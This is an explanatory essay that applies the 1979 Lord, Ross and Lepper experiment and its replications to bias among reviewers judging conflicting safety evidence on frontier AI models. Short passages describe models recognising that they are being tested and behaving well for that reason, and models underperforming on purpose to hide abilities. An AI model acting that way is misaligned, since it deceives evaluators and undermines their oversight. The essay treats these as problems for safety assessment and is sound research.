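# Biased assessment of mixed evidence in AI safety review: what the 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper experiment does and does not predict

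## What does a safety review of an AI model weigh, and why does the evidence conflict?

Biased assimilation is the tendency to rate evidence as stronger or better made when it agrees with what one already believes. In the best-known demonstration, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two conflicting studies, and each side rated the study it agreed with as better. People who judge whether an advanced AI model is too dangerous to release also work from conflicting studies, and some will have firm views about the danger before they see any results. No published experiment appears to have tested whether they behave as the 1979 subjects did, so any prediction about them has to start from what their work involves.

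The models under review are frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The companies that build them have written their own rules for deciding when a model needs more protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies.

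### Who reviews a model, and what they decide

The policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take further action. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, it must have them in place during development.

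At both companies the developer's own staff do most of the reviewing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the danger and draft a risk report, which the company later publishes with some redactions. Colleagues check the work for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

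OpenAI's staff compile test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These arrangements may be changing. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That same month, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this.

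Outsiders also review the case, largely on terms the developer sets. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their access varies a good deal. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

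All these reviewers must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the risk is acceptable, and the two answers can differ. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because Anthropic intended models to cross the threshold before AI-driven research produces an extreme speed-up in AI progress, and because safeguards can keep the risk low after a model has crossed it. A reviewer's leaning could therefore distort one answer without affecting the other.

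### The kinds of evidence

Automated tests give the model tasks that software can grade, so a company can rerun them on every version. In human trials, people attempt a demanding task with the model's help, and graders compare their work with that of people who had only the internet or an older model. In expert red-teaming, specialists follow a structured process to try to get dangerous help from the model, then rate the help they get. Companies also survey their own staff about how much of their work the model can do, as Anthropic has done in judging automated research. Finally, reviewers consider how the model has behaved in use, including accidents. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

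Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person attack the control software of a power grid. The model scores 90% on an automated test, well above the threshold the company had set, but in a trial, twenty volunteers with the model do no better than twenty without it. One reviewer trusts the test and thinks the volunteers gave up too soon. Her colleague trusts the trial and thinks the test measures book knowledge. Both explanations are sensible, and the results alone do not settle which is right.

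Anthropic faced a real conflict of this sort in April 2026. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it examined whether the model could help people with basic technical training produce known biological weapons, and for each test it named a result it would count as notable.

| Evidence | Result | What Anthropic would count as notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long automated virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | above 0.80 |
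| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | at least 0.221, the experts' average |
| Red-teaming by more than a dozen experts | median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | 2 or above |
| Trial with biologists writing a laboratory protocol | average of 4.3 critical errors out of 18 | fewer than 1.8 |

The first three results reached the mark, but the trial fell well short of it. The twelve biologists in the trial had up to 16 hours and the model's help, and any one of 18 possible errors would have made the procedure fail. A reviewer who expected danger could point out that they averaged a third fewer errors than the 6.6 averaged by a group using the previous model. A sceptic could answer that even the best protocol contained two errors, so every protocol would have failed. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the corresponding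 safeguards.

The evidence conflicts partly because the tests measure different things. Answering questions about virology is easier than writing a complete procedure without a mistake that ruins it. Some of the conflict is noise, because twelve people is a small sample. A test can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out what a model can do as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more. A test can overstate ability if the answers were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company suspected contamination in ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on which its model Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

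Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, also weakens evidence about misalignment. A model may behave well in tests because it is well-behaved in general or because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Even a long run of good results is consistent with both explanations, and a reviewer's earlier opinion of the model may determine which one they accept.

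### When models pass the tests

For several years developers could avoid much of this interpretation because their models failed rule-out evaluations. These are tests that any model with a given dangerous ability should pass, so reviewers take failure as a sign that the ability is absent.

Probability theory shows why such a test becomes less informative with use. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio determines how far a result should shift that prior. It is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

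Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Models with the ability fail the test 2% of the time, and models without it fail 60% of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 2/60, or 1/30, so it lowers the reviewer's estimate to below 1%. Now suppose models improve in general, until even those without the ability pass 95% of the time. If the new model passes, the likelihood ratio is 98/95 and the estimate rises only from 20% to about 20.5%, so it still depends almost entirely on the reviewer's prior.

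This happened to the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out a model's ability to speed up AI development substantially. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of them. In one task, the model must make code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. The company concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model was unable to speed up AI development substantially.

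Passing does not prove the reverse either, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company has sometimes treated a model as having met a threshold only because it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also tightened its controls. By 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

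When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is reassuring only under certain assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out in *Declare and Justify*. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability, and the test task must be one the model would need to be able to do to cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify them when the worry is a model acting on its own, since it might find a route no human considered or underperform on purpose.

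When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, reviewers have to rely on less conclusive evidence. Anthropic uses trends in performance, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and reports from staff who use the model, which it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Developers can instead make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, that doesn't depend on the model being incapable of harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, expected developers to rely increasingly on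 control measures and then on the model's trustworthiness, but assessing those arguments also takes judgement.

### What the 1979 finding would predict

If biased assimilation occurs among safety reviewers at all, one would expect it when experienced people with opinions assess ambiguous evidence. Three related terms have different meanings. Disconfirmation bias means examining unwelcome evidence longer and more critically than welcome evidence. Attitude polarization occurs when opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants, or has been assigned, to reach.

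The last of these matters because a reviewer's beliefs and interests may conflict. A researcher may think a new model is dangerous while her employer wants to sell it. A reassuring test result then contradicts her belief but suits her employer. Biased assimilation would lead her to find the result less convincing, while motivated reasoning on the company's behalf would lead her to find it more convincing. The 1979 finding predicts that lab staff will favour whatever they already thought. It does not by itself predict that they will play down danger, because some of them already thought the danger was great.

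Applied to a safety review, the prediction is that people who read mixed evidence about a model's dangerous abilities or misalignment will do three things:

1. They will rate the unwelcome findings as weaker than equally good welcome ones.
2. They will examine the unwelcome findings harder.
3. They will end up more convinced of what they first thought.

Any of these can happen without the others. A reviewer may dismiss an awkward trial in one line without scrutinizing it more closely. Extra scrutiny can also leave a finding as credible as before, as it did when OpenAI retested Astra after the perfect score. Whether that retest was ordinary care or disconfirmation bias depends on whether OpenAI would also have retested after a surprisingly low score, which the published account does not establish.

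The third part is the most demanding. Suppose a reviewer gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and then sees an alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 4. An even-handed reading would raise the estimate to about 31%. A biased reviewer who treats the ratio as 2 would still move towards the unwelcome conclusion, raising the estimate to 18%. To end up more convinced that the model is safe, the reviewer would have to finish below 10%. Published reviews seldom give numbers like these, but they sometimes record a change in confidence. In April 2026, Anthropic maintained its view that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". That counts against the third part in this one instance and doesn't settle the first two.

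## What did Lord, Ross and Lepper do in 1979, and what did they find?

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) predicted that people who read one study supporting their view and another opposing it would become more sure of that view rather than less. If each side accepted the study it liked and dismissed the other, both sides could take the same two studies as support, and they would end up further apart.

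The psychologists tested this using the claim that capital punishment deters murder. The claim is factual, so research can provide evidence about it, but people who favour or oppose the death penalty for moral reasons may also hold a firm opinion about deterrence.

### How the experiment worked

The experimenters first surveyed 151 Stanford University undergraduates in class, asking whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then picked 48 students whose three answers were consistent and showed strong belief, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. The results therefore concern people who had already made up their minds.

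The 48 participants read about two studies of deterrence that the experimenters had invented. One study found that the death penalty reduced murder, and the other found that it did not. One compared murder rates before and after a state brought in the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.

The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, a later paper that reports a repetition of the experiment, sets out what each subject did:

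1. The subject read a "results card" that gave only the first study's finding, then rated how far it had changed their attitude to capital punishment and their belief about deterrence. Both scales ran from -8 to 8.
2. The subject read a "criticism card" that described the study's method, with criticisms and the researchers' replies. They then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, again from -8 to 8.
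3. The subject wrote a short essay explaining these ratings.
4. The subject rated the change in their attitude and belief again.
5. The subject repeated all of this with the second study, which had the opposite finding and used the other method.

The 2014 replication used adapted materials, including invented studies with much to criticise. In one, researchers choose ten pairs of neighbouring states, matched for the share of people who live in cities. In eight of the pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate, and the researchers conclude that the penalty does not deter murderers. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers reply that they have since tried a different set and found the same pattern in seven of the ten pairs.

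This is weak evidence. If each pair were equally likely to come out either way, eight or more of the ten would still come out this way about 5% of the time. The average gap between the paired states is only about 0.1 murders per 100,000 people. A supporter of the death penalty could therefore reasonably call the study unconvincing. She would show bias if she were less critical of an equally weak study that supported her view.

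To compare the two reactions fairly, Lord, Ross and Lepper used four versions of the materials, so that neither finding was always paired with the same method. If the study that found deterrence had always been the one that compared murder rates over time, and subjects generally trusted that method more, their ratings would have mixed a preference for the method with a preference for the finding.

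| Version | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds deterrence, compares rates over time | Finds none, compares neighbouring states |
| 2 | Finds deterrence, compares neighbouring states | Finds none, compares rates over time |
| 3 | Finds none, compares rates over time | Finds deterrence, compares neighbouring states |
| 4 | Finds none, compares neighbouring states | Finds deterrence, compares rates over time |

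Each finding was paired with each method in two of the four versions, and each came first in two. With similar numbers of people in each version, a general preference for one method cancels out in the averages, as does any advantage a study gains from coming first.

The experimenters were less careful about who got which version. They appear to have run subjects in groups of four or more, given everyone in a session the same version, and alternated versions between sessions. They did not randomly assign subjects to sessions. Every subject read one study on each side, so the experiment had no control group, as later critics pointed out.

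### How each side rated the studies

As Lord and colleagues had predicted, each side found the study that confirmed its belief more convincing. These are the average ratings:

| Question and study | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study that found deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 |
| How well conducted: study that found none | -1.6 | -0.3 |
| *Difference* | *3.1* | *-1.8* |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | -2.1 |
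| How convincing: study that found none | -1.8 | 0.1 |
| *Difference* | *3.2* | *-2.2* |

Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted and 3.2 points more convincing than the other study. Opponents rated the other study higher, by 1.8 and 2.2 points respectively. If neither group tended to rate one study above the other, a difference as large as any of these would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

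The two groups were biased in different ways. Supporters rated the study they agreed with positively and the other negatively. On both questions, opponents rated the study they agreed with close to zero and the other -2.1. The groups disagreed mostly about the study that found deterrence. Their ratings of how well it was conducted were 3.6 points apart, compared with 1.3 points for the other study.

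A safety reviewer who behaved like the opponents would be hard to catch. She would be lukewarm about weak evidence for her own view and severe about the evidence on the other side, and a colleague who saw only her comments on the unwelcome evidence might mistake them for rigour.

The ratings also don't show how much each study influenced its readers. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* points out that a person can think a study is poor and still update their beliefs because of it. A reviewer might call an alarming test badly designed and still come away a little more worried. The 1979 experimenters relied on the subjects' own reports to find out whether the studies had changed anyone's mind.

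### What changed when subjects read the methods

The experiment is famous for attitude polarization. By the end, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Their beliefs about deterrence followed the same pattern, with changes of +1.4 for supporters and -1.8 for opponents.

Summaries often leave out the earlier ratings subjects gave after seeing only the results. In the table, a positive number is a shift in favour of capital punishment.

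| What subjects had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Results card: study that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Results card: study that found none | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| *Results cards combined* | *+0.6* | *-0.5* |
| Method and criticisms: study that found deterrence | +0.8 | -0.9 |
| Method and criticisms: study that found none | +0.7 | -0.8 |
| *Method and criticisms combined* | *+1.5* | *-1.7* |

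After reading a card that gave a study's result, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported shifting their views toward the finding, though less strongly when it was unwelcome. Supporters who read that a study found no deterrence reported a shift of 0.7 points against capital punishment, and opponents who read that a study found deterrence reported a shift of 0.4 points in favour.

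The participants then read how the researchers had reached the result, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. Supporters now reported an average shift of +0.7 after reading about the study that found no deterrence, and opponents reported an average shift of -0.9 after reading about the study that found deterrence. Each group's average shift was now towards its original view, whichever study it had just read.

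Supporters and opponents began to diverge before they read about the studies' methods and the criticisms of them. Each group gave more weight to the result it liked, so after the results cards their reported attitude changes already differed by 1.1 points. The gap grew to 3.2 points after they read the details. On deterrence, the factual question, the gap was 1.9 points after the results cards, more than half of the 3.2 points it reached after the details.

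Even so, the pattern matters for safety reviewers, because much of their work is reading methods. A newspaper reader may learn only that a model passed or failed a test, while a reviewer also learns how many people took part in a trial, how long they had, how the graders scored them and which version of the model they used. These details help a reviewer find real flaws, but they also give someone who dislikes the result something to object to. The Mythos Preview trial described in the previous section had only twelve biologists, and a reviewer could object to that number whether the result was alarming or reassuring.

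Reviewers still need to see a study's details, because a bare result doesn't show whether the study was any good. The subjects who shifted their views toward the result on each card were trusting findings they had no means of judging. For safety work, the experiment suggests only that access to the full methods does not by itself protect a reviewer from bias, and may give a biased reviewer more material for defending an existing view.

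Even that inference is weakened by two findings. First, subjects estimated how much their own views had changed, and later experimenters who compared attitudes before and after the reading found no polarization. Second, in the 2014 replication, the groups were already about as far apart after reading the results cards as they were after reading the details, so the evidence that the methods stage matters comes mainly from the 48 students in the 1979 experiment.

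### What the psychologists counted as an error

A person can have good reasons to trust comparisons over time more than comparisons between states, or the reverse, so subjects were not wrong simply to prefer one study to the other. But such preferences can't explain the averages, because the four versions of the materials paired each finding with each method.

In their hypothesis, Lord, Ross and Lepper described the error as drawing support from agreeable evidence "of no greater probativeness" than the evidence one dismisses, meaning that it proves no more. They write in the abstract that this happens because people are apt to accept confirming evidence "at face value" and evaluate disconfirming evidence critically, and so draw more from the evidence than it warrants.

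That complaint is about treating the two studies unequally, not about reading critically. By this standard, a reader who criticized both studies equally hard and ended up trusting neither would have done nothing wrong, while a reader who criticized only the unwelcome study would have made the error even if all her objections were correct.

We therefore can't tell from a sound objection to a worrying test alone whether the reviewer who raised it was biased. OpenAI's retest of Astra presents the same difficulty. The 1979 experimenters could compare how people treated welcome and unwelcome findings because they had invented both studies and could attach either finding to either method. Real evaluations seldom come in pairs that match in method but differ in result.

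Lord and Lepper later gave a fuller account of the cause in *Considering the opposite* (1984), written with Preston. They proposed that several biases in judgement, including this one, result from a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with what one currently believes. On this account, a supporter who accepts a study that found deterrence never asks whether she would have accepted the same method if it had produced the opposite result. She can make this mistake without wanting a particular answer, so it could also affect a safety reviewer who has no stake in whether a model is released, as long as she has an opinion about it.

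### Why people judge unwelcome arguments to be weaker

The 1979 ratings show that people marked down the unwelcome study, but not how they reached that judgment. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested one explanation. In their model, an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader accepts it more or less as it stands. If it conflicts with them, she deliberately searches her memory for something that would undermine it, such as a fact that contradicts its premise or a reason to reject its conclusion. Whatever she finds lowers her estimate of the argument's strength.

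Edwards and Smith predicted that people would spend longer on an unwelcome argument than on a welcome one, produce more thoughts about it and direct most of those thoughts against it. If the simpler explanation were right, and people just knew more facts on their own side, they would recall about the same amount of material for both arguments.

For their first experiment they surveyed 112 undergraduates at the University of Michigan. They chose seven issues that divided the students about evenly, including the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. Four to six weeks later, 54 students read 14 very short arguments on a computer, one on each side of each issue. One argument was that the death penalty should not be abolished because a person sentenced to death will never commit another crime. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7, and the computer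 timed their reading. The instructions stressed that they should judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, and ignore whether they thought it was true. Afterwards the students had three minutes to list their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue.

On five of the seven issues, students with clear views rated the unwelcome argument about half as strong as the welcome one, spent significantly longer reading it, and listed significantly more objections to its conclusion. The total number of thoughts was significantly higher for unwelcome conclusions on only three issues.

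None of these effects was significant for the two issues students had reported knowing least about, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that people may have less motive to attack an argument on an unfamiliar subject. If they are right, a reviewer might be more even-handed about a new kind of risk than about one she has debated for years. Two issues are limited evidence, though, and students had also rated the arguments about blood alcohol as weak on both sides.

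Edwards and Smith's first experiment also extended the 1979 finding to students with moderate views. These students' ratings still favoured their own side on all 14 arguments, but with so few people in each comparison, the difference was statistically significant for only four. Many safety reviewers presumably lean towards one side without a fixed conviction, so they may resemble these students more than the ones Lord, Ross and Lepper selected for their strong beliefs.

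Knowledge and strength of feeling had gone together in the first experiment, so Edwards and Smith ran a second to separate them. They gave 212 Brown University undergraduates a survey that included a test of knowledge about the death penalty, and kept only people with scores close to the average. In the experiment, 85 students, 46 opposed to the death penalty and 39 in favour, read a single argument that the penalty should be abolished because an innocent person might be sentenced to death. Students who disagreed with the argument again rated it much weaker than those who agreed, and they listed more thoughts about it, an average of 5.21 against 3.45.

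Among the students who disagreed with the argument, those who felt strongly about capital punishment listed more objections than those who felt less strongly, although both groups held equally extreme positions. The students with stronger feelings also restated the same objection in different words more often, even though the instructions had asked for distinct thoughts. Edwards and Smith suspect that people judge how well they have refuted an argument by the number of objections they raise. They regard the repetition as plainly irrational, but allow that it can be sensible to look harder for a flaw when a conclusion seems unlikely.

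Repetition of this kind could mislead readers of a written review. Six objections to an alarming result look stronger than two, but they add little if four of the six are versions of "the sample was small". A reader can check for this without knowing the reviewer's opinions.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Their participants argued against the claims they disliked and uncritically accepted the ones they liked. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they also tended to choose their own side's. A safety team makes a similar choice when it decides which tests to run next on an AI model.

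These later studies also address a possible objection to the 1979 method. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave their subjects a set of criticisms. Edwards and Smith note that this may have prompted the subjects to find fault when they otherwise would not have. Edwards and Smith supplied no criticisms, and their students still raised objections. But the 1979 method is closer to a safety review in one respect, because reviewers at an AI company often receive other people's criticisms along with the evidence and have to decide which to take seriously, as the 1979 students did.

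Students in the first Edwards and Smith experiment spent about 12 seconds reading each argument, while a safety review can involve many people and months of testing. If disconfirmation bias operates in a review, it will mostly affect which results staff choose to recheck, rather than how long they spend reading.

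## Has the 1979 result held up?

Later researchers have replicated the skewed ratings of 1979 many times, but they have found the two sides moving apart mainly when they asked participants how much their own views had changed.

### The ratings

In 2014 the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment. The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* compares their results with the original ones. The table shows how much higher each group rated the study that found deterrence. A negative number means the group rated the other study higher.

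| Question | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted | 3.1 | 3.2 | -1.8 | -2.8 |
| How convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 | -2.2 | -2.2 |

The old and new gaps differ by about half a point on average, and chance could easily produce a difference that size in groups this small.

The 2014 participants rated both studies higher than the 1979 participants had, though. On how well the research was conducted, supporters gave the study that contradicted their view 0.8, up from -1.6 in 1979, and opponents gave the study that agreed with theirs 2.3, up from -0.3. Participants still preferred the study that agreed with them, so a safety reviewer who praises every test may still favour some of them.

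Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, counted at least seven earlier published replications, all of which found biased assimilation. The replications covered topics including homosexuality, climate change and technological breakdowns, the topic closest to AI safety.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments on political bias, with more than 18,000 participants. Participants judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics, so a difference in quality could not explain the difference in ratings. The average correlation between political fit and rating was 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The bias is reliable, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. It was about equal for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). If AI safety resembles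 politics in this respect, reviewers who worry about a model will be no less biased than reviewers who don't.

Moral conviction appears to strengthen the effect. In a survey experiment with American adults, *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) found the most biased assimilation in attitudes held as moral convictions. The more a person moralized an issue, the more highly they rated scientific knowledge and expert advice that supported their side. Some people who work on AI safety see the work as a moral duty, and this result suggests they should have a colleague check how readily they accept evidence they welcome, as well as how harshly they judge evidence they don't.

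### Reported and measured change

The 1979 experiment relied on people's own estimates of how much their attitudes had changed. An experimenter can instead ask for their attitude on the same scale before and after the reading, and subtract the first answer from the second.

*The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies that used both methods. When the researchers asked people how their views on capital punishment had changed, the two sides reported moving apart, and people with extreme views generally reported larger shifts. When the researchers compared attitudes before and after, they found no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not report polarization in the first place. The researchers also expected people who reported becoming more extreme to write particularly strong essays for their side, but they did not.

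Other researchers have found the same split. This table is based on Coppock's list of the original experiment and its replications, and every study in it found biased assimilation.

| Year and subject | Largest number of participants | Did people report moving apart? | Did measured attitudes move apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, capital punishment | 48 | Yes | Not measured |
| 1985, a test of social sensitivity | 40 | Not asked | No |
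| 1989, capital punishment | 102 | Not asked | Not measured |
| 1991, technological breakdowns | 215 | Yes | Not measured |
| 1993, capital punishment | 337 | Yes | No |
| 1993, affirmative action | 109 | No | Not measured |
| 1996, capital punishment | 228 | Yes | No |
| 1997, homosexuality | 174 | Yes | No |
| 2012, climate change | 173 | Yes | No |

The 2014 replication produced both results in the same people. After reading about both studies in full, supporters of capital punishment reported shifts that added up to 2.6 points in favour of it, and opponents reported shifts of 3.1 points against. These are nearly twice the 1979 figures, perhaps because the participants answered with online sliders. Yet on a seven-point scale filled in before and after the experiment, supporters' average attitude went from 5.90 to 5.94 and opponents' from 1.81 to 1.87. Their beliefs about deterrence moved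 closer together, with supporters believing in it 0.22 points less than before and opponents 0.62 points more.

Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the same thing in a larger group. He gave 662 students short summaries of two invented studies, one finding that violent video games increase aggression and one finding no effect. Students who already believed in the effect rated the study that found it 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and sceptics rated the no-effect study 0.8 points higher. Each group reported becoming slightly more convinced of its own view. But when their views were measured on a scale from -5 to 5, the believers' average had fallen from 2.42 to 2.02 and the sceptics' had risen from -0.97 to -0.65, narrowing the gap between the groups from 3.4 points to 2.7.

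Neither method is fully trustworthy. People may be unable to judge how their own attitudes have changed, and someone who has just read two studies may feel obliged to report some change. The 1979 procedure also asked participants for their views repeatedly and had them write essays, which could have changed those views. Ross, one of the original experimenters, later defended the reported measure, arguing that it captures a person's own sense of how the information affected them.

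Measured change has a different weakness. Experimenters select people who gave extreme answers, and some of them answered more extremely than they usually would. Their next answers will tend to be milder whatever they read in between, an effect called regression to the mean. This could explain some or all of the narrowing in Greitemeyer's data and in the deterrence beliefs of 2014. Scales also limit how much further answers can move. Opponents who start at 1.81 on a scale that ends at 1 can hardly record much stronger opposition.

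In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) separated two kinds of attitude change that averages can combine. They regard it as genuine polarization when a person with a moderate view becomes extreme, and call it "articulating a position" when a neutral person forms a moderate view. They found that genuine polarization after reading mixed evidence was "real but infrequent". Their data also suggest that thinking hard about the subject, rather than the new evidence, changes people's attitudes in these experiments. If so, some of the 1979 subjects might have reported the same shifts after writing their essays without reading any studies.

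### The missing comparison

The original experiment could not test that possibility because it had no control group, which Guess and Coppock consider the main flaw in the 1979 design. Even an accurate record of how each person's views changed would not show that the evidence caused the change. To show that, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to read either the mixed evidence or something else, then compare the two groups.

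*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports three experiments run to supply the comparison. The numbers below include the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which change some of the paper's counts and estimates but not its conclusions.

The first experiment was a survey about gun control, given to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence. Others saw graphs showing the reverse, and a third group saw no evidence.

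The second experiment was about the minimum wage. Each of its 1,169 participants watched two videos, which either both supported raising it, both opposed raising it, took opposite sides, or covered dull points of state law.

In Guess and Coppock's third experiment, 686 people with clear views on capital punishment each read two studies adapted from the 1979 materials. The researchers added studies with inconclusive results and randomly assigned each person to one of six combinations, such as two studies supporting the death penalty, or one opposing it and one inconclusive.

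If unwelcome evidence made people dig in, it would have pushed them away from its conclusion. It did not do so on average in any of these groups:

| Who | Unwelcome evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of gun control | Graphs against stricter laws | 7 percentage points fewer supported stricter laws |
| Opponents of gun control | Graphs for stricter laws | 2 percentage points more supported stricter laws |
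| People who wanted a high minimum wage | Two videos against | Preferred wage $1.70 lower |
| People who wanted a low minimum wage | Two videos in favour | Preferred wage $0.60 higher |
| Supporters of capital punishment | Each study finding that it increases crime | Belief in deterrence 0.36 points lower, out of 7 |
| Opponents of capital punishment | Each study finding that it reduces crime | Belief in deterrence 0.31 points higher, out of 7 |

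The gun-control effects are measured relative to seeing no evidence, and the minimum-wage effects relative to watching one video on each side. The smallest effect, among opponents of gun control, could easily be due to chance, and the $0.60 rise falls just short of statistical significance. On a broader measure of gun-control views, the evidence made almost no difference to anyone. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the effects had weakened but were still present at least ten days later.

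Attitudes to the death penalty moved less than beliefs about deterrence. Going from two studies against it to two in favour would raise supporters' approval by 0.68 points and opponents' by only 0.23, while both groups' belief in deterrence would rise by about a whole point. That makes sense, since many people favour or oppose executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Similarly, a safety reviewer might accept that a model is more capable than she thought without changing her mind about its release.

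Two of the experiments also directly test the effect of mixed evidence. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters who read one study on each side believed in deterrence 0.28 points more than supporters who read two inconclusive studies. Among opponents, the difference was 0.30 points in the same direction. In the minimum-wage experiment, one video on each side raised the preferred wage by about 50 to 60 cents among people at both ends of the debate, compared with the videos on state law. Attitude polarization would have moved the two sides in opposite directions.

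One result in the minimum-wage experiment lends some support to polarization, as Guess and Coppock accept. People who watched a particular pair of opposing videos gave more widely scattered answers than people who watched the videos on state law. But the scatter would also grow if everyone moved towards the evidence and some moved much further than others. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that an average can hide a minority whose original views grow stronger. They looked for such people by party, ideology and strength of opinion and did not find them, but the test cannot rule them out.

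Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, gave people far more to read than the 1979 experiment did. They randomly assigned some of their 1,011 participants to receive a large set of credible facts about gun control, some for and some against their existing views, and paid them modestly to learn it. These participants learned the unwelcome facts as well as the welcome ones, and their views became more moderate, a change still visible a month later. This experiment is closer to a safety review than the 1979 one in two respects, since reviewers also work through a lot of material and have a reason to get it right.

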